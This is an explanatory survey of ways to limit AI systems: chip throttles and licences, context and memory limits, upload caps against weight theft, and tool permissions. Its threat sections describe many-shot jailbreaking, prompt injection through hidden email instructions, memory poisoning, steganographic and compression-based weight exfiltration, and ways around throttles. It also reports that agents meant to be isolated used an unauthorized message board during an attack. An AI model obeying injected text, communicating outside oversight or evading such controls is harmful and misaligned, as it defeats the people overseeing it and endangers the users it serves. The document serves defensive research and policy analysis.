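In *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, Ma and Forzani (2026) and two colleagues at Princeton University worked out how to slow a chip while it is running. Export controls already limit the speed of chips sold to some countries, but those limits are permanent, and a full shutdown stops everything on the chip. The researchers wanted a throttle with several settings, placed where no software, including an AI agent, could reach it.

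### Reading the prompt and writing the answer

A language model handles a request in two phases. In the first, called prefill, it reads the whole prompt at once. The chip can fetch a block of the model's parameters from memory and use it for thousands of tokens, so it spends most of its time on arithmetic. In the second, called decode, the model writes its answer one token at a time. The chip has to fetch the parameters again for every new token and does little arithmetic with them, so it spends most of its time waiting for data.

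Ma and Forzani chose four controls, all of which act on the chip's memory. Three affect the L2 cache, a fast store that all of the chip's processing cores use:

- *Cache size.* The chip stops putting new data into part of the cache. Prefill reuses a lot of data, so it slows down when that data no longer fits and the chip has to fetch it from slower memory. Decode reuses little and hardly notices.
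- *Cache latency.* The chip holds each request for data for a set number of clock cycles before answering it. During prefill, the cores have plenty of other calculations to do in the meantime. During decode, they mostly have to wait.
- *Cache bandwidth.* The cache may send only one response every few cycles, which mainly slows prefill because it needs so much data.
- *Shared-memory access.* Each core has its own small memory, divided into 32 banks that it can normally read at the same time. The control reduces that number, to as few as four, and again mainly slows prefill.

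### What the simulation found

The researchers tested the controls in AccelSim, a program that simulates a graphics chip cycle by cycle, with settings that resemble an Nvidia A100. They did not build a chip. The table shows how much speed the simulated chip lost when a control cut a resource to one-eighth of normal or raised latency to eight times normal. It also shows how much hardware the controls need, measured in flip-flops, which are small circuits that each store one bit.

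| Control | Loss of speed in prefill | Loss of speed in decode | Added flip-flops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cache size | 80% | 3% | 5,120 |
| Cache latency | 3% | 80% | 10,680 |
| Cache bandwidth | 66% | 19% | 10,400 |
| Shared-memory access | 63% | 17% | None |

The overall effect of an 80% loss of speed in one phase depends on that phase's share of the total time. If a request takes one second to read and nine seconds to answer, cutting the cache to one-eighth of its size would lengthen the total from 10 seconds to about 14, while raising the latency eightfold would lengthen it to about 46. A throttle that has to slow every kind of request therefore needs at least two controls.

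How well each control works also depends on how many tokens the chip processes together. A busy server answers many users at once, and as the groups of tokens get larger, decode starts to behave like prefill. In the simulation, the latency control worked well on small groups and the other three worked well on large ones, and the changeover came between about 512 and 1,024 tokens. An operator could therefore weaken the latency control by grouping more requests together, unless one of the other controls was also on.

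After a deep cut, prefill settled at its new speed within about 5,000 cycles for shared-memory access, 5,000 to 7,000 for cache bandwidth and 80,000 for cache size. Cache size takes longest because old data remains usable until new data replaces it. On an A100 running at 1,410 MHz, 80,000 cycles last only about 57 microseconds. The paper gives 50 milliseconds, which appears to be an error. The researchers could not show a settling time for decode in the same way.

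Ten thousand flip-flops would use less than a thousandth of 1% of the 80 billion transistors in an H100, the A100's successor.

Ma and Forzani also ran six programs for tasks such as scientific computing and graphics, and the cache controls slowed them far less than they slowed the language models. Switching off some of the chip's cores slowed nearly everything. But a throttled chip slows a language model that is answering a doctor's questions just as much as one that is attacking a hospital's network.

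Newer chips have similar memory systems, so the researchers expect the same pattern there, though the exact losses may differ.

### Whether a slower model is less capable

Ma and Forzani treat a model's capability as proportional to both the quality of its output and its throughput, the number of tokens it produces per second. On this view, running a chip at one-fifth of its normal speed cuts the model's capability by 80%.

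That holds only if speed matters to the task. At one-fifth speed, an hour's work takes five hours, with the same result. If capability means what a system can do at its best, slowing the chips hasn't changed it. Multiplying quality by throughput would also give a slow expert the same rating as a fast novice, although the novice may never be able to do the expert's work.

A deadline changes this, because a slower model can use fewer tokens before time runs out. Only then does a throttle work like a limit on reasoning length. In the AI Security Institute's illustration, a model with 50 million tokens succeeds 30% of the time. If a deadline allowed that many tokens at full speed, it would allow 10 million at one-fifth speed, and by the same logarithmic pattern the success rate would fall to about 17.5%. Without a deadline, it would stay at 30%.

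Someone in a hurry can also use more chips. If a share f of the work can be divided among n chips, and each chip takes s times as long as normal, a job that would take one unthrottled chip an hour takes:

hours = s × ((1 − f) + f / n)

This is a version of Amdahl's law, a standard rule for estimating how much extra processors speed up a program. For chips running at one-fifth speed (s = 5), it gives:

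| Share of work that can be divided | Time on five chips | Time on a very large number of chips |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 hour | Almost none |
| 80% | 1.8 hours | 1 hour |
| 50% | 3 hours | 2.5 hours |
| None | 5 hours | 5 hours |

Five throttled chips therefore make up all the lost throughput when the work splits into independent parts, such as searching a thousand programs for flaws, but much less of it when each step depends on the one before.

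The formula ignores the time chips spend exchanging data. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* points out that latency and memory problems make a group of small chips much less useful than their combined computing power suggests. The loss is large when the chips share one calculation, but small when each works on its own task. The cost of the extra chips may be a bigger obstacle. At the essay's price of $40,000 for an H100, using five chips instead of one would add $160,000.

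Ma and Forzani note that a throttled user could avoid the slowdown by switching to a weaker model, and they count this as a success. Switching does reduce what the user can do, but a user who cares more about the answer than the delay has no reason to switch.

### Which harms slowing limits

Slowing helps most when people are racing to stop something. Suppose an agent writes 50 tokens a second and its operator needs six hours to notice an attack and shut it down. The agent can write about 1.1 million tokens in that time at full speed, but only 216,000 at one-fifth speed. Since long attacks take millions of tokens, the difference could decide whether one succeeds. In general:

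tokens before shutdown ≤ tokens per second × response time

This caps how much the agent can write, provided that it cannot move to other chips and the response time stays the same. Ma and Forzani likewise argue that a slowdown allows time for investigation.

Slowing the chips also limits harms that depend on volume. If a company has no spare chips, throttling all its chips to one-fifth speed cuts its output to one-fifth, whether that output is fraudulent email or AI research. A throttle could therefore help with pacing, although it would slow useful work by just as much.

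Slowing the chips does almost nothing against harm that needs only a short output. Instructions for making a weapon are just as dangerous if they take 50 seconds to appear instead of 10, and an agent can delete a database with a single command. Software that an agent has already written and started on an ordinary computer also still runs at full speed. Limits on an agent's actions address damage from its commands and programs more directly.

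### Meters, expiring permissions and a cap on running speed

The Princeton throttle acts on one chip at a time. Aguirre (2025) would limit whole AI systems by requiring chips to get permission from a "governor", which by default would be the company that sells them. He proposes this in *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of the essay that also proposed a training cap of 10²⁷ FLOP.

Under metered use, the governor licenses a certain amount of training or running, counted in hours, operations or tokens. When the user has used it up, the chip needs a new licence. If each licence covers only a small amount, the governor can stop a model by not issuing another.

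The size of the licence determines how quickly a governor can stop a chip. With one-hour licences, the chip can run for at most another hour after the governor decides to stop it. Shorter licences would stop it sooner but require more renewals, and 100,000 chips would need 2.4 million renewals a day even with hourly licences. A governor could also use the meter to lower a chip's average speed, by issuing one hour's worth of operations every five hours. But the chip could still use them all at full speed in the first hour, which a throttle would prevent.

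Aguirre also proposes a cap on running speed, starting at 10²⁰ FLOP per second. A model with 100 billion active parameters needs about 2 × 10¹¹ operations per token, so a system at the cap could in theory process 500 million tokens a second, or 43 trillion a day. That is about 20 times OpenRouter's estimated daily traffic. The cap is meant to prevent superintelligence and would not restrain an ordinary hacking agent.

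Aguirre's measure of speed covers systems that spread their work across several chips, which a limit on single chips can miss. Keep The Future Human's *Appendixes* define a system's running speed as the computation behind its next output divided by the time since the last one. That computation includes every calculation that could have changed the output, even one by another model, since a person last made a significant change to the input. Five throttled chips working on one answer are therefore counted together.

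But a chip can't detect which other models helped to write the text it receives, so enforcing this definition would require records that link systems to one another. Aguirre suggests a simpler hardware approach, which limits the size of a cluster by allowing each chip to connect only to chips on an approved list. It would be less effective against separate clusters whose agents cooperate by exchanging short messages, which requires only an ordinary internet connection.

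Aguirre concedes that the limits would need revision. As chips get faster, smaller clusters and eventually perhaps single chips would reach the same number of operations per second, and better algorithms might make a lower cap necessary.

### How close the hardware is

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviews 20 mechanisms for monitoring or controlling AI chips and grades their readiness. "Near-term" mechanisms need engineering but no fundamental research. Mechanisms graded "requires R&D" are plausible but have no working prototype, and nobody has a clear way to build the "speculative" ones.

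| Mechanism | Readiness |
|---|---|
| Counting operations on the chip | Requires R&D |
| Checking licences remotely | Near-term with existing security features; requires R&D to resist states with physical access to the chip |
| Off-switches built into the chip | Requires R&D |
| Slowing or disabling chips remotely | Requires R&D; politically speculative |
| Requiring several parties to approve a training run | Speculative |

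Parts of these mechanisms already exist. According to Ansari, H100 chips have counters for the operations they perform and secret keys fused in at the factory. But engineers designed the counters to find faults, and firmware, the low-level software that controls the chip, can access them. A dishonest owner might therefore be able to falsify the readings.

Ansari also describes an "offline licensing" proposal from the research organisation RAND, in which a chip slows to 1% of its normal speed when its licence expires. An hour's work would then take more than four days. Licensing a chip's capabilities is not new commercially, since Intel has sold processors with features that customers pay to unlock.

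*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) describes how a licence could work. Thousands of small security blocks are spread across the chip, and each controls a piece of essential circuitry. A block generates a random number, and the governor signs it with a secret key. If the signature is valid, the block adds to its usage allowance, which falls as the chip works. When the allowance reaches zero, the block disables its piece of the chip. The block generates a new number for each licence, so the owner cannot reuse an old licence.

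Ansari says that 10,000 blocks of up to 40,000 transistors each would take up less than 1% of an H100, but he doubts that such small blocks leave enough room for protection against sophisticated attacks.

Time is a greater obstacle than space. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip metering, which would then take another four years to become widespread. If they had started in April 2026, when his paper appeared, metering would become widespread between late 2031 and 2034. The AI Futures Project's median forecast is that AI will be doing nearly all white-collar work by July 2027.

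A cruder version could come much sooner. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) rates restrictions built into chips as low in readiness because no functional prototypes exist. It gives its highest rating to data-centre controls, such as switching off chips or limiting the connections between them. Graphics chips can also normally lower their clock speed to save power. A cooperative company could use this feature to slow its own models, but it could also speed them up again.

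### Who may slow a chip, and when

Ma and Forzani leave open who should control their throttle, but they describe two ways to trigger it. The chip could analyse the model's behaviour and slow it down without outside help, but this depends on advances in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Alternatively, a trusted authority could send a signed message. The throttle changes its setting in a single cycle, so nearly all of the delay would come from noticing the danger and deciding to act.

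An attacker who can't forge the message might still block it, and the chip would then continue at full speed. Expiring licences avoid this problem because the chip slows down or stops unless it keeps receiving permission. However, a broken connection or a failure at the governor could then stop thousands of chips in legitimate use. The safer choice depends on whether a missed attack or a false alarm would do more damage.

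Sharing the key makes abuse harder. Aguirre suggests that a chip could require signatures from N of M governors. If a licence needs three signatures out of five, a thief must steal three keys to forge one, and three governors must refuse before the chip stops. If it needs all five, any single governor can stop the chip. Ansari notes that nobody has settled how to choose the signatories or what should happen when one doesn't respond.

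Many governments would object to letting a foreign power slow their computers. Ansari considers this the main obstacle to remote slowing, because a few countries, led by the United States, dominate the production of advanced chips.

US lawmakers are not moving towards a throttle either. The Chip Security Act, which Congress was considering in November 2026, concerns the location of exported chips. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), a version of the bill offered to the House of Representatives, states that it does not direct officials to require mechanisms that hinder a chip's function, "such as a kill switch". It also exempts chips in the United States, where most leading AI companies are based.

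Nvidia says it wants "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." in its chips. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* quotes and agrees with this position, even though the Fund supports the bill. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law objects that even a requirement to verify a chip's location could create new security holes. A throttle would make such holes more dangerous, since anyone who stole its key could slow down other people's computers.

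The dispute over location checks also shows how hard it is to establish what chipmakers can do. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the proposed tracking "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster said that Nvidia, one of the association's members, privately told him it could implement the measures (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026).

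### Older chips and physical tampering

A throttle in new chips has no effect on the millions already in use. Suppose a company's chips all run at the same speed, and it replaces 80% of them with chips throttled to one-fifth of that speed. The company keeps 36% of its original throughput, and more than half of that comes from the old chips. It could also reserve the old chips for the work that the throttle was meant to slow.

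A firmware update could give some existing chips a weaker form of control. *Keep The Future Human* proposes starting with such updates and moving to new hardware later, because only new hardware would be robust in the long term. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) includes methods for locating and monitoring existing AI chips. These would cover old chips in known data centres, but a hidden cluster would remain outside the limit.

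New chips are vulnerable too if their owner wants to defeat the throttle. Ma and Forzani allow for an attacker who has physical access to the chip, but assume that nobody can alter its circuits. They also argue that an AI agent could gain little by rewriting its software for the reduced resources, because the programs they tested already adapt well, but they did not have an agent try it.

Ansari divides attackers into three groups to examine the assumption about tampering. Companies that want to avoid a rule will mostly look for weaknesses in firmware and licence checks, which existing security methods can largely address. Well-funded criminal groups could also measure a chip's power use to extract its secrets, or disturb its voltage as it checks a licence. States can open a chip and edit its circuits with specialised equipment.

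Editing circuits one chip at a time is too slow and expensive for a cluster of thousands. Ansari therefore argues that the hardware only has to cost companies and criminals more to defeat than to obey, and that inspectors should be able to find the evidence when a state tampers with it. The seals on a truck's speed limiter work similarly. A flaw that a state secretly added during design or manufacture would be harder for inspectors to find, because it could disable the throttle in an entire production run without leaving a mark on any chip.

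## Limits on context, memory and outgoing data

Operators can limit how much text a model takes into account at once, how much it keeps between sessions, and how much data leaves the computers it runs on. Slowing a chip, by contrast, leaves the model with all the information it had before.

### How much a longer context helps

Developers now advertise context windows of up to millions of tokens, but models often use long inputs poorly. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) compared 26 models on questions about documents, at context lengths of 32,000 and 128,000 tokens. The median accuracy loss at the longer length was 10.4 percentage points. One model lost nothing, while Llama 3.1 405B lost 26.5 points. Most models also made up more answers about things that did not appear in the documents.

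Several of those models are now old, but newer tests show a similar decline. *LEAPS* (2026) tested 30 models on state tracking (following a situation that changes through a text) and pattern learning (working out a rule from observations), with inputs of 8,000 to 512,000 tokens. Performance on both fell as inputs grew, including among models that performed similarly on simple recall tests.

Which model performs best also depends on context length. Among the 26 models in *ATLAS* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led at 128,000 tokens and Claude Opus 4.6 led at a million. The same cap would therefore restrict some models more than others.

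Part of the difficulty is finding the right passage in a long text. But *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) cites experiments in which accuracy fell as length increased, even when the model was given exactly the passages it needed.

Longer training windows also stop helping at some point. According to *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026), performance tended to level off or fall once the training window was roughly 10 to 100 times the average length of the test texts. For texts of 1,000 tokens, that would be about 10,000 to 100,000 tokens.

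Lowering a context cap from a million tokens to 128,000 may have no effect on a task that needs 20,000, or might improve the result if it keeps irrelevant text out. The cap restricts a model only when the task needs more text than fits, and even then an agent can often work through the material in pieces.

### Long prompts and misuse

In 2024, Anthropic's researchers found a safety reason to keep prompts short. They filled prompts with up to 256 invented exchanges in which an assistant complied with harmful requests, then added a real request at the end. The more exchanges the prompt contained, the more often the model complied. Anthropic called this many-shot jailbreaking. In one test, changing the prompt before it reached the model cut the attack's success rate from 61% to 2%.

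If each example takes 100 tokens, 256 examples take about 26,000 tokens. A context limit low enough to prevent this attack would also stop a model from reading a 100-page contract at once.

Developers have instead added defences that don't depend on prompt length. Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 Protections* describes the measures the company introduced with Claude Opus 4 in 2025. ASL-3 is its standard for protection against sophisticated attackers other than states. Separate classifiers monitor the model's inputs and outputs and block a narrow class of material about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A classifier that checks the answer can catch such material however many examples the prompt contains, although Anthropic expects people to find new ways around its defences.

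The 2024 trend may also weaken in very long prompts. Many-shot jailbreaking relies on the model picking up a pattern from examples, and *LEAPS* found that pattern learning gets worse as prompts get longer. This is only indirect evidence, because learning a rule in a test is different from complying with a jailbreak.

### What wiping an agent's memory is meant to prevent

Using a model does not change its parameters. A new session starts with an empty context unless the scaffolding adds text saved from an earlier one. An operator can forbid saving text between sessions and can also block messages between copies of the model running at the same time. A plan that takes fifty sessions should then fail, and a mistake in one session should not affect the next.

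Anthropic relies partly on this separation. In its 2026 risk report on the model Claude Mythos Preview, it argues that limits on context and communication make it hard for a complex plan, or an unusual prompt that makes one copy misbehave, to spread to many copies of the model. Copies can still reach one another by editing code, sending internal messages or asking users to post something, but automated monitors or employees watch these channels. The company thinks someone would probably come across a large piece of suspicious information if it reached hundreds of copies over a few days.

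That helps against attacks that take days, but much less against quick, permanent damage. Anthropic also acknowledges that models could find unmonitored channels or communicate on the open internet. It considered this risk low for Mythos Preview, partly because few people had access to the model. In July 2026, however, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated used an unauthorized message board while attacking the model-sharing platform Hugging Face.

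### How memory comes back

An agent that loses its context can continue from a summary, a file of notes or a message from another agent. It can also use retrieval, in which software searches saved text and adds relevant passages to the context.

These substitutes need little space. Suppose an operator limits each session to 100,000 tokens, and the agent leaves itself a 1,000-token note at the end of each one. Over fifty sessions, it can do 5 million tokens of connected work, even though each note is only 1% of the session limit. Deleting the notes may not be enough, because the agent can also work out what to do next from its unfinished work, such as a half-written program with comments. An agent that isn't allowed to save anything can't do much useful work.

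Saved text can also lose the record of where it came from. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) warns that maintaining a memory can change which information survives, where it appears to have come from and what the agent may use it for. For example, a stranger's email might ask an agent to send copies of all invoices to a new address. If the agent's summary leaves out the sender, the request may later look like the user's own preference.

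*MemHarmBench* (2026) was designed to test agents for a failure in which an agent can save an outside instruction as a rule and follow it in a later session, after the original text is gone.

Agents can pick up such instructions without the user noticing. *Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution* (2026) studied agents that run in the background on a user's behalf. The researchers placed misleading social content where the agents would find it and varied how strongly a prompt told them to save their memories. In tests without web search, the average rate at which the content influenced later sessions rose from 17.8% to 75.6% across four levels of prompting. Ordinary saving was enough to cause this influence, so the prompts did not have to mention the misleading content.

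Harmless memories can cause problems too. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) followed agents through five streams of tasks, using seven memory designs. In one case, routine work had made it seem normal for an agent to handle material close to passwords and other credentials. The growing memory had also diluted the cues that might have led the agent to hide the credentials.

Agents without memory also made more safety errors later in a stream, because the tasks changed. A simple before-and-after comparison would therefore overstate the effect of memory. The researchers used probe tasks to separate the effect of memory from that of the changing tasks, and still found that the risk grew over time in both types of agent.

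Wiping memory can remove dangers, but it also removes what the agent has learned about its user. More selective limits also have drawbacks. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a test in which restricting what an agent recalled reduced leaks of private information, but also made the agent share less of the information it was allowed to share. The survey adds that poisoned memories can spread and be hard to remove.

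*The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) recommends separate controls on writing, keeping, retrieving and deleting memories. An operator could then let an agent remember a user's preferred date format but require approval before it saves a new rule about payments.

Operators have good reason to keep their own records even when an agent's memory is cleared. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a summary by the security blogger at rud.is, Anthropic is moving towards keeping data from its most capable models for 30 days. The company had caught several attacks only by looking across many requests.

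### Upload caps and the theft of model weights

Limits on outgoing data mainly protect the model itself. Anyone who steals its weights can run it without the developer's safeguards, but first has to get a very large file out of the data centre. A model with 500 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up one terabyte (TB), or 8 × 10¹² bits. The time needed to send it out is:

time = size / outgoing rate

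Sending out one terabyte of data at one gigabit per second takes 8 × 10¹² / 10⁹ = 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours. If only 10 gigabytes (GB) may leave each day, it takes 1,000 / 10 = 100 days.

A limit on outgoing data also limits theft through the network. If only 10 GB leaves a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 GB that way, whatever method they used, as Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) point out in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*. A thief can compress the weights, but the compressed file still counts towards the limit. Limits on context and memory don't give such a bound, because a short summary can replace a long conversation.

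### What Anthropic has deployed

In 2025, Anthropic announced that its ASL-3 measures included "preliminary egress bandwidth controls". These limit how fast data can leave the systems that hold the model weights, and security systems can block traffic when unusual bandwidth use suggests a theft. Anthropic expects the limits eventually to be low enough that stealing the weights before anyone notices would be very difficult, even for an attacker who had broken deep into its systems. Its announcement gives no figure for the limit.

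The risk report on Mythos Preview claims only that the controls make the theft of "multi-terabyte" weights slower and easier to detect. Anthropic's ASL-3 protections as a whole are not meant to stop states or sophisticated insiders. The August 2026 report still lists egress limits among ten main security controls. According to rud.is, the report redacts the caveats on six of them without identifying which six.

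Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) more tentatively proposes detecting theft through a model's public interface and limiting the rate of access if the threat proves plausible.

### The traffic that customers need

A company with no customers could set its cap on outgoing data close to zero. The average response is 600 tokens, or 2,400 bytes at about four bytes per token, so a cap of 10 GB a day allows roughly 4 million responses. OpenRouter handles an estimated 2 trillion tokens a day, or about 330 million requests, whose responses would total 800 GB.

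A compromised server could hide stolen model weights in ordinary responses by choosing between equally plausible words so that its choices encode the weights, a technique called steganography. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) proposes rerunning requests on a trusted server and checking whether the model would have produced the same tokens. In tests on one model, this cut the share of traffic that could carry stolen data to less than 0.5%. At that rate, the minimum time to steal a 1 TB model through 1,000 GB of daily traffic rises from about one day to more than 200.

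Checking can't close the channel completely, because honest servers also produce small differences. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026) found in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* that some very slow leaks escaped detection. Such leaks may be too slow to carry a whole model but could still carry a small secret.

A long delay also makes a stolen model less valuable. At METR's estimated doubling time of 3.6 months, the time horizon of leading models would grow about 3.5-fold in 200 days. A thief who wanted to compete with the developer would have an outdated product, but a model that could help design a weapon would still be just as dangerous.

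### Compression on both sides

Developers can lower the cap without serving fewer customers if they compress the model's answers. In 2024, Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* proposed placing a weaker model, whose loss the developer could accept, on both sides of the capped connection. The weaker model predicts what the stronger one will write, so the developer only has to send out the information needed to correct those predictions. The user's prompt doesn't count toward the cap because it is incoming data.

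The post illustrates this with a future model whose weights take up 100 TB. If it wrote a short book of 100,000 tokens for each of 8 billion people, it would produce 8 × 10¹⁴ tokens. At an optimistic 0.1 bits per token, the books would compress to 10 TB, a tenth of the size of the weights. At 1 bit per token, they would take up as much space as the weights. In a small experiment, compression got below 1 bit per token but seemed unlikely to reach 0.1 without further measures.

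Rinberg and colleagues tried a more extreme method, in which a small model answers a question and then improves its answer by asking a stronger model ten yes-or-no questions, so only ten bits count toward the cap. On harder tests, this corrected 7% to 38% of the small model's mistakes on problems that the stronger model could solve. But some of the improvement came from the small model reconsidering its work, since it also corrected some mistakes when it answered its own questions.

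Thieves can also compress a model's weights. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, compressed a 1.5-billion-parameter model about 16-fold and then repaired it with a little extra training. Its score on a general knowledge test fell only from 56.5% to 54.9%. A thief has time for a slow repair, whereas a company that runs a model needs to use the compressed weights quickly. The researchers think larger models might compress 100-fold or more, although they did not test how well such a model would work afterwards.

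| Outgoing rate | 1 TB of weights | Compressed 16-fold | Compressed 100-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 8 minutes | 80 seconds |
| 1,000 GB a day | 1 day | 1.5 hours | 14 minutes |
| 10 GB a day | 100 days | 6 days | 1 day |

The table assumes that the thief can use all the outgoing traffic. Brown and colleagues also considered a thief who controls 200,000 customer accounts and can hide data in a tenth of what those accounts receive. Under their assumptions, stealing a 1.8-trillion-parameter model compressed 32-fold would take about 188 days if each account received ten pages of text a day. If each also received one image a day, it would take less than four days. *A developer that adds images, voice or video to its service therefore makes a cap much harder to keep low.*

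### Making the cap hold

A software cap does little if the thief controls the computer that enforces it. Redwood Research suggests cables that physically cannot carry data faster than the cap, with several independent devices counting what passes through them. The count would also have to cover hidden signals, such as the timing of messages. Guards would still have to stop people from carrying the weights out on a storage device.

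*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) proposes building a physical limit into the boundary around the computers that hold the most sensitive weights. The limit is meant to prevent theft even if all other security measures fail. The draft standard is for laboratories that want protection against the most capable states by 2028 or 2029.

The limit would also affect the developer, which would have to move any data above the cap on encrypted storage devices. This could make it impractical to train one model across several sites. The draft leaves this problem open.

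Even a perfect cap on the volume of outgoing data doesn't protect small files. A megabyte of code describing a valuable training method would use 0.01% of a 10 GB daily allowance. An intruder could also leave the weights where they are and use the model inside the data centre.

A cap also doesn't stop customers from training their own model on the answers they receive (distillation). Anthropic's August 2026 report, as rud.is summarises it, treats about 10,000 transcripts as enough for a successful distillation attack if they also improve the copy's dangerous skills. At 10,000 tokens each, those transcripts would take up about 400 MB, or 4% of a 10 GB daily cap. Anthropic therefore shortens or paraphrases some of the reasoning that customers can see, though it describes these defences as "not yet highly robust" against deliberate attempts to get around them.

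## Limits on tools and permissions

Permissions can be more selective than a cap on outgoing data, which counts bytes regardless of content or recipient. An operator can let an agent email the user's colleagues but nobody else, or read a database without changing it. The guiding rule is least privilege, which means giving a program only the permissions its task requires. Security engineers have followed this rule since the 1970s, but it is harder to apply to an agent because neither the user nor the operator knows in advance which steps the agent will take.

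### How software checks a tool call

A tool call names a tool and gives values for its arguments, such as an email's recipient and text. Because the scaffolding carries out the calls, an operator can add a program between the model and its tools. The program checks each call against a list of rules and either passes it on or returns an error.

The simpler alternative is to give the agent a password or access key at the start and let it do whatever the account allows. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) argues for checking every tool call instead, because a valid key doesn't show that the user wanted that particular action. Kodathala (2026) measured such checks in *aiAuthZ* at no more than 0.03 milliseconds each, while the models took between 1.1 and 12.5 seconds to respond.

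A fixed rule consistently allows or blocks the same call, however persuasive the text that led the model to make it. A model's own judgement is much less reliable. Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools*, tested four models with prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent will read. Without added defences, their carefully written attacks succeeded 84.8% of the time on average.

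### Least privilege at four levels

| Level | What a rule restricts | Example for an email agent |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | Which tools the agent may use | It may read email but not delete it |
| Argument | Which values it may give a tool | It may send messages only to the user's own address |
| Data | Which information it may handle | It may not open messages marked confidential |
| Delegation | Which permissions it may pass to another agent | A sub-agent that writes summaries cannot send anything |

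The right permissions depend on the task. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a site where programmers track their work. On the site, the agent needs only to open that issue and write in its comment box. If the user then asks for a summary of the same issue, the agent no longer needs to write there.

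A phone app is easier to restrict than an agent because its developer knows what it does and can list the permissions before anyone installs it. For an agent, a person or another program has to work out the permissions from a request of a sentence or two, then revise them as the task changes. By then the agent may have read text an attacker wrote. Clearing its context before each revision would be safe, but the agent would lose what it had learned.

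### Why permissions do not form one dial

Suppose an email agent can read private data, read untrusted text and send messages. Each ability may be tolerable alone, but together they let a stranger steal the user's data by sending an email with hidden instructions. The table shows what an attacker could do if the agent follows such instructions.

| Abilities of the agent | What the hidden instructions could achieve |
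|---|---|
| Reads private data and untrusted text | Distort the agent's answer, but not send the data to anyone |
| Reads untrusted text and sends messages | Send spam or fraudulent messages, but not reveal private data |
| Reads private data and sends messages | Nothing, because the agent never reads them |
| All three | Send private data to the attacker |

A dial that counted these abilities would rise by 50%, from two to three, when theft first becomes possible. It would also show the same risk for every agent with two abilities, although the hidden instructions have no effect on one of them.

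An inbox holds both private messages and text from strangers, so an agent that can read it already has two of the three abilities. The operator can still restrict the third, sending. Without a sending tool, the agent can summarise the inbox on screen but can't answer anyone. Limiting just the recipient argument to the user's own address removes most of the danger, because hidden instructions then can't make the agent forward the inbox to a stranger. The agent can still email the summary to the user.

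A dangerous combination of permissions can also be spread across several agents. One agent might read payroll records and write reports to a shared folder, while another reads the folder and emails customers. Together they could leak the payroll, even though neither has all the permissions needed to do so alone. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) therefore proposes mapping which agents can influence one another through shared resources or messages, and reviewing their permissions together.

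Parisel's model also labels resources by whether they need protection from disclosure or from alteration, and neither need naturally ranks above the other. The model gives them equal weight when calculating risk, but this is a policy choice, and a hospital and a newspaper might reasonably weight them differently.

### Permissions that change during a task

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that adjusts an agent's permissions as it works. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in a particular email.

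1. At the start, the agent may only search for that email.
2. The list asks for a summary of recent emails, posted to the user's account on Slack, a workplace chat service. The agent now needs to read emails, look up the account and send Slack messages. Because these are new permissions, they require approval.
3. The agent looks up the user's Slack name. Progent then narrows the permission so that Slack messages can go only to that name, which requires no approval.
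4. One of the recent emails contains hidden instructions to forward the inbox to an attacker. The agent obeys and calls the email-sending tool, but no rule allows the call, so Progent blocks it and returns an error. The agent then posts the summary as planned.

A language model writes these rules, since nobody could write them by hand for every request. But hidden instructions might deceive that model too. Progent therefore compares the old and new rules with an SMT solver, a program that tests whether logical statements can be true. If A(P) is the set of tool calls that the old rules P allow, new rules P′ take effect automatically only when:

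A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

A change to the agent's rules needs approval unless the new rules allow nothing that the old ones blocked. Between approvals, the agent's permissions can therefore only shrink. In the tests, 6% of changes required approval.

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated banking, travel, Slack and office tasks in which attackers plant instructions in the material the agent reads. The agent and the rule-writing model were both GPT-4o.

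| Setting | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| No defence | 39.9% |
| Initial rules only, never updated | 2.5% |
| Updated rules, with every new permission approved automatically | 1.0% |
| Updated rules, with a person reviewing them | 0% |

Most of the improvement came from the initial rules, which the model wrote before the agent had read anything an attacker could have altered. The guarantee about shrinking permissions can't explain the 1.0% result, because the researchers automatically approved every expansion to simulate a careless user. That result depends on how well the model wrote the rules, and a different model might write worse ones, though attack success stayed below 5% with the other models the researchers tried.

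The rules also worked better than an earlier defence that removed whole tools. That defence ignored the arguments in tool calls, so it either removed a tool the agent needed or left it available for any purpose.

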